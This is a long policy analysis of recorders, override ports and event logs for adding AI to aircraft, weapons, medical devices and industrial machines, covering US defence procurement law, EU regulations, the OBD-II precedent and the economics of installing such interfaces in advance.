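A system can authenticate a message, or check who sent it, without encrypting it. NCSC treats authentication as essential between controllers and field equipment, and encryption as critical where data crosses the network's boundary. A monitoring tap can still read messages inside a plant if they carry an authentication code but are not encrypted.

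Access controls can also lock out authorized people. Digital certificates usually have expiry dates, and an operator whose certificate expired overnight must still be able to stop the tank from overheating. NCSC describes "break-glass" access, which bypasses the usual controls in an emergency and should trigger the highest level of alarm whenever anyone tries to use it. A hand switch beside the valve is simpler still because it needs no password.

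### Hand switches and unused ports

A remote intruder cannot operate a switch that works only by hand. For critical security controls and obsolete systems, NCSC suggests limiting administration to people on site. The safety controllers at the refinery had a similar protection, a physical key that must be in a certain position before anyone can change the program. Security researchers later reported that someone had left the key in that position. An alarm that sounds whenever the key is in that position would catch the mistake.

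A hand switch at a pumping station is not enough if the operator is 40 minutes' drive away and dangerous pressure can develop in 30. The owner could allow a remote command that disconnects the AI and starts the fallback controller, but require someone on site to reconnect the AI or change the safety limits. An intruder with remote access could then interrupt the AI but not remove the plant's protection. This arrangement suits only systems whose fallback controller can run safely until somebody arrives.

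Interfaces installed years before an AI is fitted are also vulnerable because nobody is likely to be watching them. The NCSC advises owners to remove unused services and ports, and to open connections only when they need them. Disabling a port in software is a weak defence, because an intruder with administrator access can enable it again. A cable that ends in a capped connector, with no electronics attached, is safer than a live port because a remote intruder cannot turn it on. The cable still has to appear on the drawings, since the people who installed it may have left by the time it is needed, and someone will have to test it before use.

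### What pilots said about 25-hour recordings

Locks and diodes don't restrict people who are entitled to read the data, and employees may have reason to worry about those people. The FAA received 114 submissions on its proposal for 25-hour voice recorders, and 37 commenters raised the issue of privacy.

Several pilots' unions feared that recordings would reach people with no right to hear them. The Teamsters union and four individuals warned that pilots would censor themselves if they expected their employers to misinterpret a conversation, and that this could lead to accidents because crews depend on speaking freely. Other commenters expected the recordings to lead to discipline, lawsuits or prosecution. The Independent Pilots Association asserted that some countries already use voice recordings to treat accidents as crimes, contrary to international standards. Three individuals objected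 that the longer recording would expose conversations from earlier flights unrelated to the accident. On a busy short-haul aircraft, these could involve several other crews.

The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that nobody had reported the agency misusing a recording. The length of the recording would not change these protections. But after an investigation the recorder goes back to its owner, and the FAA wrote that the owner's use of the data is "outside FAA's jurisdiction". It told pilots to raise such concerns with the operators. In concluding that the safety benefit outweighed the privacy concerns, the FAA considered only data under its own control. The reply is convincing about the FAA's own use of the recordings, but it largely fails to address pilots' fears about how their employers might use them. Other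 laws or union contracts may offer some protection.

In many airline programmes that routinely analyse flight data, only a "gatekeeper" can connect a flight's data with the names of its crew. The gatekeeper is often a pilot whom the union trusts, and the arrangement has proved workable.

An event log for AI could cause more friction than a voice recorder, because one of its purposes is to show when a person overrode the machine. A nurse who expects to have to justify every override may let a doubtful dose go ahead. A hospital could store staff names separately from the log and let an investigator link the two only after a patient has been harmed. Developers looking for faults in the model rarely need to know which nurse intervened.

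### When the owner lacks the data rights

The owner of a machine does not always have the information needed to modify it. The US Air Force supplied its own flight control computers for the retrofit of the older F-16s, but according to the notice reproduced by HigherGov, BAE Systems, their original manufacturer, "owns all data rights". The retrofit also had to leave the computer's existing functions and connections unchanged. A company without the original drawings and test results would have struggled to guarantee this, and the contract went to BAE.

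The notice does not show whether BAE's ownership raised the price or delayed the work. The Air Force found a company able to convert its computers, so the case shows dependence on one supplier rather than complete exclusion. If BAE had closed or lost interest in 40-year-old electronics, the spare card slots might have been of little use.

Ownership of a file format can have a similar effect. A hospital that can download a pump's log but has no description of its format may be unable to interpret it. Signing keys can cause a worse problem. If a device accepts a new gateway only with the manufacturer's digital signature, and the manufacturer goes out of business, nobody can authorize one.

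### Contract terms and vendors' objections

Buyers should prevent this before the purchase, while they can still go elsewhere. NCSC tells buyers to check whether the contract lets them set and enforce requirements for updates, access control, monitoring and forensic records. It also asks manufacturers to provide enough documentation for operators to assess the risks of a connection, especially when the operator is buying a complete, ready-to-run system. For an oversight interface, the documentation should give the name, unit, range and timing of every signal, and list every command the port accepts. The contract can also require that logs be exportable in a published format, with no separate licence or fee. Before paying, the buyer should ask for a sample file and try to read it with its own software.

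Under *escrow*, the manufacturer deposits its source code and development tools with an independent company, which releases them to the owner if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy or the end of support. Deposits go out of date, and an owner may discover ten years later that the code no longer compiles. The contract should therefore require a new deposit with each major version, and a test that someone other than the manufacturer can build the software from it. The owner also needs engineers who can understand the code.

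Escrow is a poor solution for keys, because a vault holding the key to every pump of one model would attract intruders for much the same reason as the telephone companies' wiretap systems do. Letting each owner install its own keys is safer, since nobody then needs the manufacturer's.

Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. They have often paid for the development themselves, and source code or detailed drawings could help a competitor copy the product. A description of the signals at a port reveals much less, so a buyer who asks only for that has a stronger case. Vendors also fear that customers will blame them when another company's software sends a command that causes an accident. This fear is a good reason to log the source of every command, but it hardly applies to a port that only sends data. Supporting one format for 30 years also costs money, which the buyer should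 expect to pay.

A secret format slows intruders down, but its protection is permanently lost once it leaks, whereas an owner can replace a stolen key. Some vendors nevertheless argue that openness weakens security. Medical device manufacturers made a related argument in 2021, when the US Librarian of Congress considered an exemption letting owners and repair companies bypass software locks to maintain equipment. The FDA advised that the exemption would not necessarily endanger the devices' cybersecurity. The Librarian granted it, and two manufacturers' associations sued to overturn it.

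## Procurement rules and product law that could require the interfaces

A hospital can require a published log format in its purchase contract for a pump, but that doesn't help another hospital that bought the same pump on different terms. Covering every pump of that model requires a standard that buyers cite or a law that every seller must follow. Several such rules already exist, though most were written for other purposes, such as cheaper upgrades, cleaner exhaust or protection from hackers.

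### Whom each kind of rule binds

A contract binds the parties that sign it. If the owner of the heated tank orders a new controller with a port for copying its signals, the owner can refuse to pay for one without the port. The duty starts when the parties sign and can be as detailed as they like. It doesn't bind the company that makes the controller's circuit boards unless the supplier repeats the clause in its own contracts, and it doesn't change the controllers the owner bought earlier.

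A technical standard is binding only when a contract or law refers to it, so IEEE 1547's communication port is compulsory only where a state or utility has adopted the standard. In the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may use another method but then has to show that the product meets those requirements.

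A product law binds everyone who sells in a territory, whatever the buyer asked for. In the EU it usually applies when a manufacturer or importer first supplies an individual unit, known as *placing on the market*. Two identical machines can therefore come under different rules if one is supplied a week later. Authorities can fine the seller or order the product off the market, but an owner who bought a machine before the law took effect can normally keep it for the rest of its life.

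A very large buyer can use contracts to achieve much the same thing as product law. The US Department of Defense is the main or only customer for many of its suppliers, so its purchasing rules can shape what they build.

### The modular design requirement for US weapons

Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the largest weapons programmes to use a modular open systems approach (MOSA) "to the maximum extent practicable" if they received approval to begin technology or system development after 1 January 2019. A 2021 law extended the requirement to other defence programmes.

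The law treats an interface as a boundary between components, defined by its electrical, mechanical, data or other characteristics. The programme has to verify that each relevant interface follows a widely supported standard or comes with a full description. That description must give the data format in machine-readable form, show how the interface relates to existing standards, and explain what each field means. For the heated tank, it would state that register 12 holds the valve position and that 600 means 60.0%, which an engineer fitting a recorder 20 years later would need to know.

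The 2021 law also covers offices that maintain existing weapons. If an old contract did not include the interface descriptions, the office must try to obtain them through a contract change or separate negotiations, "to the extent practicable". Few of the other rules apply to existing systems in this way. But the law only helps the office obtain documents, and a fully documented aircraft may still lack the wiring an interface needs, such as a connection to the tail.

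For the largest programmes, the U.S. Code's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development* also covers later additions. A programme that uses a modular open system approach (MOSA) must identify components that may be added later in the platform's life. Before full development starts, the responsible official must find in writing either that the main interfaces are clearly defined and the government has arranged to get the necessary rights to them, or that MOSA is not practicable. A programme office could use this procedure to reserve a place for an AI's recorder, although the law does not require it to.

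Congress changed the test in December 2025 by removing a reference to widely supported standards that had applied at the start of full development. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, which describes an earlier version of the bill, gives the aim as non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces without specified consensus standards. The defence publication War on the Rocks reports that the final act requires interfaces of this kind. Software can use a machine-readable description of an interface to translate one component's format into another's, so the two need not share a standard. A recorder could work with such a platform, but its supplier would have to prepare a translation for each type of aircraft or vehicle instead of selling one product for all.

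The law lists MOSA's purposes as incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability. It does not require a log or a way to disconnect a component. The interfaces that programmes choose to open may also not be the ones oversight needs. GAO advises programmes to use open standards where modules are likely to change, often fail or have to work with other systems, because managing thousands of open interfaces would be costly and impractical. The connection between a flight control computer and the control surfaces may go unchanged for decades, so a programme could reasonably leave it closed, even though an override for an AI pilot might have to go there.

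### What 20 weapon programmes did

GAO's January 2025 audit examined 20 programmes that had started after Congress first passed the requirement. Fourteen reported using MOSA to at least some extent, including all six of the Army's. A few of the 14 had designed the whole system for competitive upgrades, while others had opened only the connections they needed to work with other equipment.

None of the 20 programmes could show the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) a formal analysis of the costs and benefits of a modular open systems approach (MOSA). Programmes that declined to use MOSA mostly cited the added cost and delay during development. GAO objected that buying a weapon may account for only 30% of its lifetime cost, and that the savings from MOSA should come later, in maintenance and upgrades.

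The B-52 radar programme had planned to use a modular open systems approach (MOSA) so that the new radar could take new technology through 2050 and beyond. It was then told to save money by using a radar that other aircraft already carried. Officials estimated that opening up that radar's design would cost $40 million to $60 million, and they dropped the MOSA plan on the basis of an informal analysis. The estimate works out at about $530,000 to $790,000 for each of 76 aircraft, a range that includes the $590,000 per aircraft the Air Force is paying for crash-survivable recorders. Officials had also worried about delay, but the programme fell ten months behind its baseline schedule anyway, partly because of test failures.

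Without a proper analysis, nobody can tell whether dropping MOSA was a mistake. The Air Force has saved the money if it never upgrades the radar, but it may pay more than $60 million in extra engineering if it does so several times before the B-52 retires. GAO's argument would be stronger with measured savings, which are scarce. Defence officials mentioned savings on a patrol aircraft and on submarine combat systems, but the two studies they supplied were an unvalidated consultant's analysis and a piece of graduate work.

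The Navy's AARGM-ER, which attacks radar sites, and the Air Force's Stand-in Attack Weapon provide a closer comparison because both derive from the same older missile. The Navy programme decided it couldn't afford MOSA, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had made a business case. The Air Force programme at first proposed to repackage the Navy's systems to fit inside an F-35. The Air Force's acquisition leaders rejected this and told the programme to use a modular standard for air-launched weapons. The programme asked for money to do so and received it.

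The Air Force office for such weapons now requires that standard in all its new programmes. It also supplies ready-made contract language and tools for checking that a component complies. Air Force officials told GAO that companies have begun to include the standard in bids for Navy weapons without being asked. A buyer who wants recorder connections on several kinds of platform could copy this approach, which would leave each programme office with much less to work out for itself.

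The requirements were often weakest in the documents sent to suppliers. Only four of the 14 programmes that reported using MOSA specified the minimum set of major components in their requests for proposals. One Army missile programme left MOSA out of its request, although the contractor later signed an agreement that included it. A supplier that learns of a requirement after setting its price can charge extra or resist, so any important interface should be specified in the first request.

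### A rule that may leave the policy manuals

GAO made 14 recommendations, and the department agreed with them. By August 2026, according to GAO, the department had carried out three. The Army had explained more fully what its acquisition documents must contain, and the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had each published a guidebook. The other 11 recommendations remained open, and several of the promised changes are due by March 2027.

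The department's guidebook tells programmes to weigh costs against benefits but gives no method for doing so. In June 2026 a department representative told GAO that the department was not working on one and was concentrating on making MOSA a core part of its requests to contractors.

The representative also said that the department planned to move away from setting MOSA requirements in policy. Instead, acquisition leaders would say that they expected every programme to use MOSA, and specialists would shape the details. The statutory duty remains, but programme managers would have fewer written instructions on how to meet it.

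The Air Force missile is some evidence for this plan, because an instruction from senior leaders succeeded where the statute alone had not changed the Navy's programme. But a platform may need its interfaces long after those leaders have left. The largest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). An official who insists on a recorder connection in 2026 might have to rely on several successors to keep it in the design until 2038. The requirement is therefore safest in the signed contract, with a test that the supplier must pass before delivery.

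### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense has a separate policy for weapons that choose their own targets. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If a person picks the targets, the weapon is at most semi-autonomous.

Several of the directive's requirements call for something like oversight interfaces. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the weapon must show them its status. If it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The people responsible for the technology must be able to audit it. Before the weapon enters service, reviewers must confirm that somebody will monitor changes in its data and surroundings,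 and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive doesn't expressly require an event log, list any signals to record or set a period for keeping records. A programme manager might conclude that a log is necessary because auditors could hardly check what a weapon did without some record, but another might decide that design documents and test results are enough.

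Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use. This includes existing weapons modified to add autonomy. If engineers gave an old F-16 software that selected and attacked targets by itself, officials would have to review the new design. A large change to the algorithms can require another review. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

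The review starts only when someone proposes adding autonomy, so the directive doesn't require an aircraft without AI to have a monitoring tap, a recorder or an override. It also doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to an AI pilot in a cargo aircraft, which could crash into a town. Even in a fighter, an AI that only steers and leaves the choice of targets to the human pilot probably wouldn't need the senior review.

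Congress has been considering more rules on the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A person can exercise such authority only if someone fits the aircraft with working equipment to receive the order and stop the AI.

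### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much more specific about logs and overrides. Its main requirements apply to *high-risk* AI systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

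Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, those people must be able to ignore, override or reverse the AI's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A company that breaches its main duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

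AI in a physical platform can become high-risk in two ways. First, it can be a safety component of a product, or the product itself, if EU product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. An infusion pump with AI that sets the dose would normally qualify. Second, it can be a safety component used in managing certain infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

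The second category is narrower than it looks, because the Act's introductory text describes these safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure or the public but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. On that reading, an AI that monitors a heating network for dangerous pressure would be high-risk, while an AI that runs the network's valves might not be. Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, so the model that controls the heated tank might not be classed as high-risk unless it also counts as a safety component under a product law.

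The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements on logging and oversight into account when it writes new rules under aviation and vehicle law. The requirements do not apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles. This avoids two sets of certification for one aircraft, but any requirement for the interfaces depends on rules that may take years to write. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first detailed proposals on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Military systems fall outside the Act, so it does not require the interfaces in European fighters.

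### Later dates and old systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 to AI used in areas such as infrastructure, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The harmonised standards that companies needed were late, and amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

AI systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. When the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it said the exemption should cover every unit of a model if the manufacturer had sold at least one before the relevant date and left the design unchanged. On that view, a company that sold its first AI-controlled pump in July 2028 could keep selling identical pumps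 for years without the required log.

This kind of grandfathering may matter less for AI than for hardware. A supplier can leave a pump casing alone for 15 years, but a supplier that retrains its model every few months may soon make a change large enough to end the exemption. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to describe updates as minor or put off useful ones.

These duties begin only when AI is fitted, and they fall mainly on the AI's supplier, who may have no control over the machine underneath. Suppose a company sells a model for an old ventilator. It can log the model's inputs and outputs and put a stop button on the screen. But halting "in a safe state" also requires a fallback that keeps the patient breathing, and the ventilator's maker may have provided no way to switch to one. The AI supplier then has to negotiate with the maker, add equipment or give up the sale. The Act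 could encourage manufacturers to include connections early, because a ventilator without them would be harder to sell to customers who expect to add AI.

### Machinery from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots, presses, lifting equipment and many other machines, but not aircraft, weapons or most road vehicles. Some of its recording duties apply whether or not the machine contains AI.

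A machine will have to identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easy to obtain at any time. It must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, authorised or not, and of changes to the software or its settings. A log of interventions and of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Some machines without AI will therefore already keep the version history an auditor needs.

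A second duty applies to software-based safety systems whose behaviour can change as they learn. The machine must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for one year after collection. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The second duty covers less than the phrase "safety-related decisions" suggests. If a learned model steers a robot arm and an ordinary light curtain cuts the power when a person steps through, the light curtain performs the safety function and doesn't learn. The model's commands therefore may not need recording, even though a bad command could throw a heavy part across the room. Both recording duties exist only so that manufacturers can prove their compliance when an authority gives reasons for asking. An owner who wants the data to investigate a fault has to secure access in the contract.

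Most machines must also have an emergency stop, as they did under the older directive. Its advantage is that it's independent of the machine's software. But it usually stops everything, so operators can't use it to disconnect the AI and keep the machine running under simpler control.

Owners of older machines can come under the Regulation if they make a *substantial modification*. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protection. Whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the machine it affects. If the owner of a 2015 press adds an AI that moves it faster and has to redesign the guards and their safety controls, the owner may have to meet the 2027 requirements. An AI that works within the existing guards might not trigger those requirements.

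If the manufacturer of a press foresees an AI connection, assesses its risks and documents its limits, a later owner who stays within those limits has not made an unforeseen change under the definition. That could spare the owner a new assessment, which is a good reason to pay for a documented port on a machine that may run for 30 years.

The 2026 amendments also exempt AI in machinery from having to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. The Commission can instead write equivalent health and safety requirements into the machinery rules. Until it does, the AI-specific record required for a machine will be the narrower one in the Machinery Regulation.

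### EU laws on data access and cybersecurity

Two broader EU laws apply to products whether or not they contain AI. The Data Act covers *connected products*, which collect data about their use and can send it out. If a manufacturer first sells such a product in the EU after 12 September 2026, the user must have easy, secure and free access to its data in a common machine-readable format. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret the data. A law like this would have strengthened the position of the hospitals that needed a licence to study their own pumps' alarms.

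However, the Data Act lets manufacturers decide much of what can be monitored. It covers only data that the manufacturer designed the product to make retrievable, so a controller may still use a reading internally and then discard it. The Act sets no minimum list of signals and requires no archive. Small manufacturers are largely exempt.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027 to most products with software and a data connection, including industrial controllers. These products must record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to functions and changes to data, although the user can opt out. A controller sold in 2028 could keep a better record of who changed a set point than the heated tank's old controller does. The law is about security, as section 524B is for American medical devices, so a manufacturer might leave routine commands from an authorised AI out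 of the record. Medical devices, cars and certified aircraft come under other laws. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

### The diagnostic port in cars

The OBD-II on-board diagnostic port is a good precedent for an interface that became useful in ways its designers had not planned. California adopted the requirement in 1989 because a car's emission controls could fail without the driver noticing. Manufacturers phased it in from the 1994 model year, and since 1996 all new cars sold in the United States have had it. A mechanic plugs a reader into a standard 16-pin socket near the steering wheel to get fault codes and live measurements, such as engine speed and coolant temperature. When the car detects certain faults, it also saves a snapshot of the engine's condition, which is a small example of triggered recording.

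Other people soon found uses for the socket. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency let states inspect newer cars by reading data from the socket instead of measuring their exhaust. Insurers gave drivers plug-in devices that recorded how they drove, and delivery companies used similar devices to track their vans. Crash investigators often use the socket to download data from a car's event data recorder. The regulators of 1989 did not have to predict mobile data networks to allow these uses. They specified a connector, a location and a short list of physical measurements, most of which the engine computer already used, and left several pins free for manufacturers.

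Manufacturers could at first choose among several signalling methods for the standard socket, so a diagnostic reader had to support them all. All new cars had to use the same method, called CAN, only from the 2008 model year. The compulsory data mostly concerned emissions, the subject of the rule. Codes for brakes and airbags often remained in the manufacturer's own format, and the original requirement did not cover battery-electric cars, which have no exhaust.

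The port could also be abused. It was meant mainly for reading data, but on many cars it gave direct access to the data bus that connected the engine, brakes and other systems, and the bus did not check who had sent a message. In 2015 researchers at the University of California, San Diego showed that they could remotely apply or disable the brakes of a Corvette at low speed by sending text messages to an insurance device plugged into the port. Some manufacturers have since put a gateway behind the port that blocks commands from unapproved tools, but independent repairers have complained that it also hinders their work.

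The port has been less useful for adding AI. Openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can fit to many existing cars, usually connects through a harness at the factory camera behind the windscreen, because it can intercept the steering commands there. It works only on cars whose makers already installed electronic steering and a suitable camera. The port was designed to report exhaust faults, so it could help monitor such a system but would not provide a reliable way to disconnect it.

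### What starts the duty, and which machines escape

Rules specific to AI or autonomy generally apply once someone adds it to a system. The rules that apply before then came from regulators concerned with crashes, pollution, hacking or upgrade costs, so they require the signals that suited those purposes.

Whether a rule covers older machines depends largely on whom the regulator controls. A product law has little power over a machine after it is sold. An airline or power company must comply with safety rules for as long as it operates, so its regulator can set a deadline for retrofitting equipment the company already owns. The flight recorder and grid monitoring rules cover old units this way. Most factories and hospitals have no equivalent rule requiring them to retrofit an AI log.

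| Rule | Interface required | Trigger | Coverage of older units |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flight data recorder rule, 1997 | Recorder with a fixed list of measurements | New aircraft from set dates | Upgrade within four years, with shorter lists and some exemptions |
| US 25-hour voice recorder requirements | Longer sound recording | New aircraft from set dates | Airliners by May 2030; many private aircraft probably exempt |
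| NERC CIP-015 | Network monitoring; data kept on anomalies | Deadlines for utilities, starting in October 2028 | Included at covered sites; low-impact systems exempt |
| IEEE 1547-2018 | Communication port and adjustable limits | New generator, where a state or utility has adopted the standard | None |
| Section 524B, US medical devices | Security plans and patches; no compulsory log | Application to FDA since 29 March 2023 | Only after a change that needs FDA review |
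| OBD-II | Standard socket, fault codes and live engine data | New car; all models since 1996 | None |
| US MOSA law | Documented connections between modules; no log or override | New defence programme | Interface documents for existing weapons, where practicable |
| Directive 3000.09 | Auditable technology and a way to deactivate functions; no explicit log | Development of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Included when someone adds such autonomy |
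| EU AI Act | Automatic event log, human oversight and a means of stopping the AI | High-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly; AI for public authorities by August 2030 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Software-version and intervention log; decision data for learning safety systems; usually an emergency stop | New machine from 20 January 2027 | Only after a substantial modification |
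| EU Data Act | User access to data the product makes retrievable | New connected product after 12 September 2026 | No duty to redesign |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Record of security-related activity | New product from 11 December 2027 | Only after a substantial modification |

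## Which provisions to require before the AI is known

If every new ventilator or controller had to support an AI log, owners would pay for equipment that many would never use. If regulators wait, only the owners who install AI pay, but they pay for a retrofit. Choosing between these policies requires estimating both costs.

### A break-even rule

Installing one interface in a new machine at the factory costs *c*, and keeping it in working order until somebody needs it adds upkeep with a present value of *M*. If the builder leaves the interface out, the owner pays nothing now, but with probability *p*, an AI that needs it arrives *T* years later. The owner then pays *R* for the retrofit and suffers a loss *L* while waiting for it.

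Early installation avoids *R* and *L* only if the old interface suits the new AI, which has probability *q*. If it doesn't, the owner pays for the retrofit anyway. The expected saving is therefore *p*·*q*·(*R* + *L*). Because it lies *T* years ahead, the owner divides it by (1 + *r*)^*T*, where *r* is the discount rate, roughly the yearly return the money could earn elsewhere. Early installation pays when

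*c* + *M* < *p*·*q*·(*R* + *L*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*

The FAA prices a voice recorder at $5,209 extra at the factory and $25,000 for a replacement. Leaving out upkeep and losses for now, and using a discount rate of 7%, *p*·*q* must exceed 5,209/25,000 × 1.07¹⁰, or about 0.41, for early installation to save money if the need arises in ten years. If it arises in 20 years, *p*·*q* must exceed 0.81. Beyond about 23 years, early installation loses money even if the owner is certain to need the equipment.

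These thresholds are probably somewhat high, because $5,209 is an upper limit and the $25,000 excludes labour. If the difference at the factory were $1,000, they would fall to 0.08 and 0.15.

The discount rate also matters a great deal. The FAA calculated the total cost of its rule as $69.7 million at 7% and $103.7 million at 3%. At 3%, future savings count for more, so early installation is easier to justify.

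| Discount rate | Years until need | *p*·*q* needed if *L* = 0 | *p*·*q* needed if *L* = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 7% | 20 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 3% | 20 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The last column is for an override with the same prices as the recorder. The AI flies without it for the three years the retrofit takes. If each aircraft has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a $100 million accident that the override would have prevented, *L* is 3 × $100 million/10,000, or $30,000. That more than halves the thresholds.

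An airline would not bear all of that $30,000, since some of the harm would fall on passengers and people on the ground. An airline that put only its own losses into the formula could reasonably decline an interface that a regulator, counting everyone's losses, would require. This is the main economic reason not to leave the decision to purchase contracts.

Upkeep can cost enough that early installation is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a technician has to test the interface every year, at $200 a time. Over 20 years at 7%, that has a present value of about $2,100. With *L* at zero, it raises the 20-year threshold from 0.81 to 1.13, which is higher than any probability can be. An interface that needs no upkeep is therefore much better value than one that is slightly cheaper to build but needs regular testing.

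### Paying for the right to expand

Economists call an early provision a *real option*, meaning that the buyer pays now for the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. In *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006) use the example of a parking garage. They assume drivers will want 750 spaces on opening day and another 750 ten years later. If that forecast were certain, the best design would have six floors and a net present value of $6.24 million.

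The team then ran 2,000 scenarios in which demand could differ from the forecast by up to half. The average value of the six-floor garage fell to $2.87 million, because empty floors lose money and a full garage can't take extra cars. A better design had four floors and columns strong enough to carry more. The stronger columns added 5% to the construction cost, or about $0.7 million. In the simulation, the owner added a floor whenever demand exceeded capacity for two consecutive years. This design had an average value of $5.12 million, which is $2.25 million more than the six-floor garage and about $2.2 million more than a fixed five-floor garage.

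A strong column will still hold up a floor in 20 years, so *q* is close to 1 for the garage. A data port is less certain to be useful by then. The garage's owner also expects demand to grow, whereas the owner of an infusion pump may have no plans to add AI.

De Neufville and colleagues also cite the bridge over the Tagus at Lisbon, which engineers designed so that a railway could be added later. The bridge opened in 1966 and trains began crossing in 1999. At a 7% discount rate, a dollar saved in 1999 was worth about 11 cents in 1966. Engineers still had to add a second set of main cables for the trains, so *R* should include only the later work that the early spending avoids.

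The garage example also shows that calculating with an average forecast can give the wrong answer. Suppose an AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in 25. With the recorder prices and a 7% discount rate, using the average of 15 years gives a threshold of 0.57. Averaging the discounted savings from the two cases instead gives 0.46, because arriving ten years early raises the savings more than arriving ten years late lowers them. An owner who is very unsure when AI will arrive therefore has a somewhat stronger case for preparing than the average date suggests.

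Studies of power stations built ready for carbon capture disagree about whether preparation pays. *A novel modeling based real option approach for CCS investment evaluation* found a clear cost saving from preparing two common types of plant. *The Questionable Merits of Carbon Capture Readiness* is more cautious, because the value of preparation depends on the timing and likelihood of the retrofit, which competes with other ways of cutting emissions. Similarly, an owner may replace an old machine instead of adding AI to it, which lowers *p*.

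### When waiting is better

The break-even formula leaves out the value of learning more before deciding. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how much this can matter with a policy that cuts pollution at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so an ordinary calculation favours acting now. But in ten years the government will know whether each ton of pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and if it does $10, the policy isn't worth its cost. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears from the environment half as fast, the damage is harder to undo, and acting now is better by $162 million.

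An owner can't put off the decision for a single aircraft and still pay the factory price, but a regulator can delay setting a rule for aircraft that nobody has built yet. The FAA's forecast implies about 1,500 new aircraft a year, so if the regulator plans to review the evidence in three years, today's decision concerns only about the first 4,500. The formula should therefore use the values of *p*, *q* and *T* for those aircraft, and the rule should include a review date.

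### Collingridge's dilemma

The historian of science David Collingridge described a more general form of this problem in 1980. As Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but people then know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects often become evident only after a technology is widely used and people depend on it. The cut-off setting in Germany's solar inverters followed this pattern.

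Recent work applies the dilemma to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He advised keeping options open and preferring decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply.

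Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, raised the good objection that flexibility costs money, and a buyer who refuses to predict anything can't tell how much of it to buy. The mistakes it guards against might be rare or trivial. The break-even formula depends on predictions of *p*, *q* and *L*, and without them there is no reason to spend $5,000 on an interface instead of $50 or $500,000.

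Croy answers that, with most technologies, people know something about the effects while there is still time to act. In 1908 nobody could foresee what cars would do to the air, but in 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better. AI on the heated tank is closer to the case of the electric car. Nobody knows which model will run the tank in 2040, but the steam valve will still have a position between 0% and 100%, and the batch will still spoil at 95 °C. A provision that depends only on facts like these has a good chance of suiting whichever model is fitted.

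### Sorting the candidates

*CO₂ Capture Ready Power Plants* (Irons, Sekkappan and colleagues, 2007) addresses a similar problem. It separates early investments needed to make a later retrofit feasible from those that might only save money. A provision for oversight interfaces belongs in a minimal set if adding it later would be very expensive or impossible and its design depends more on the platform than on the AI.

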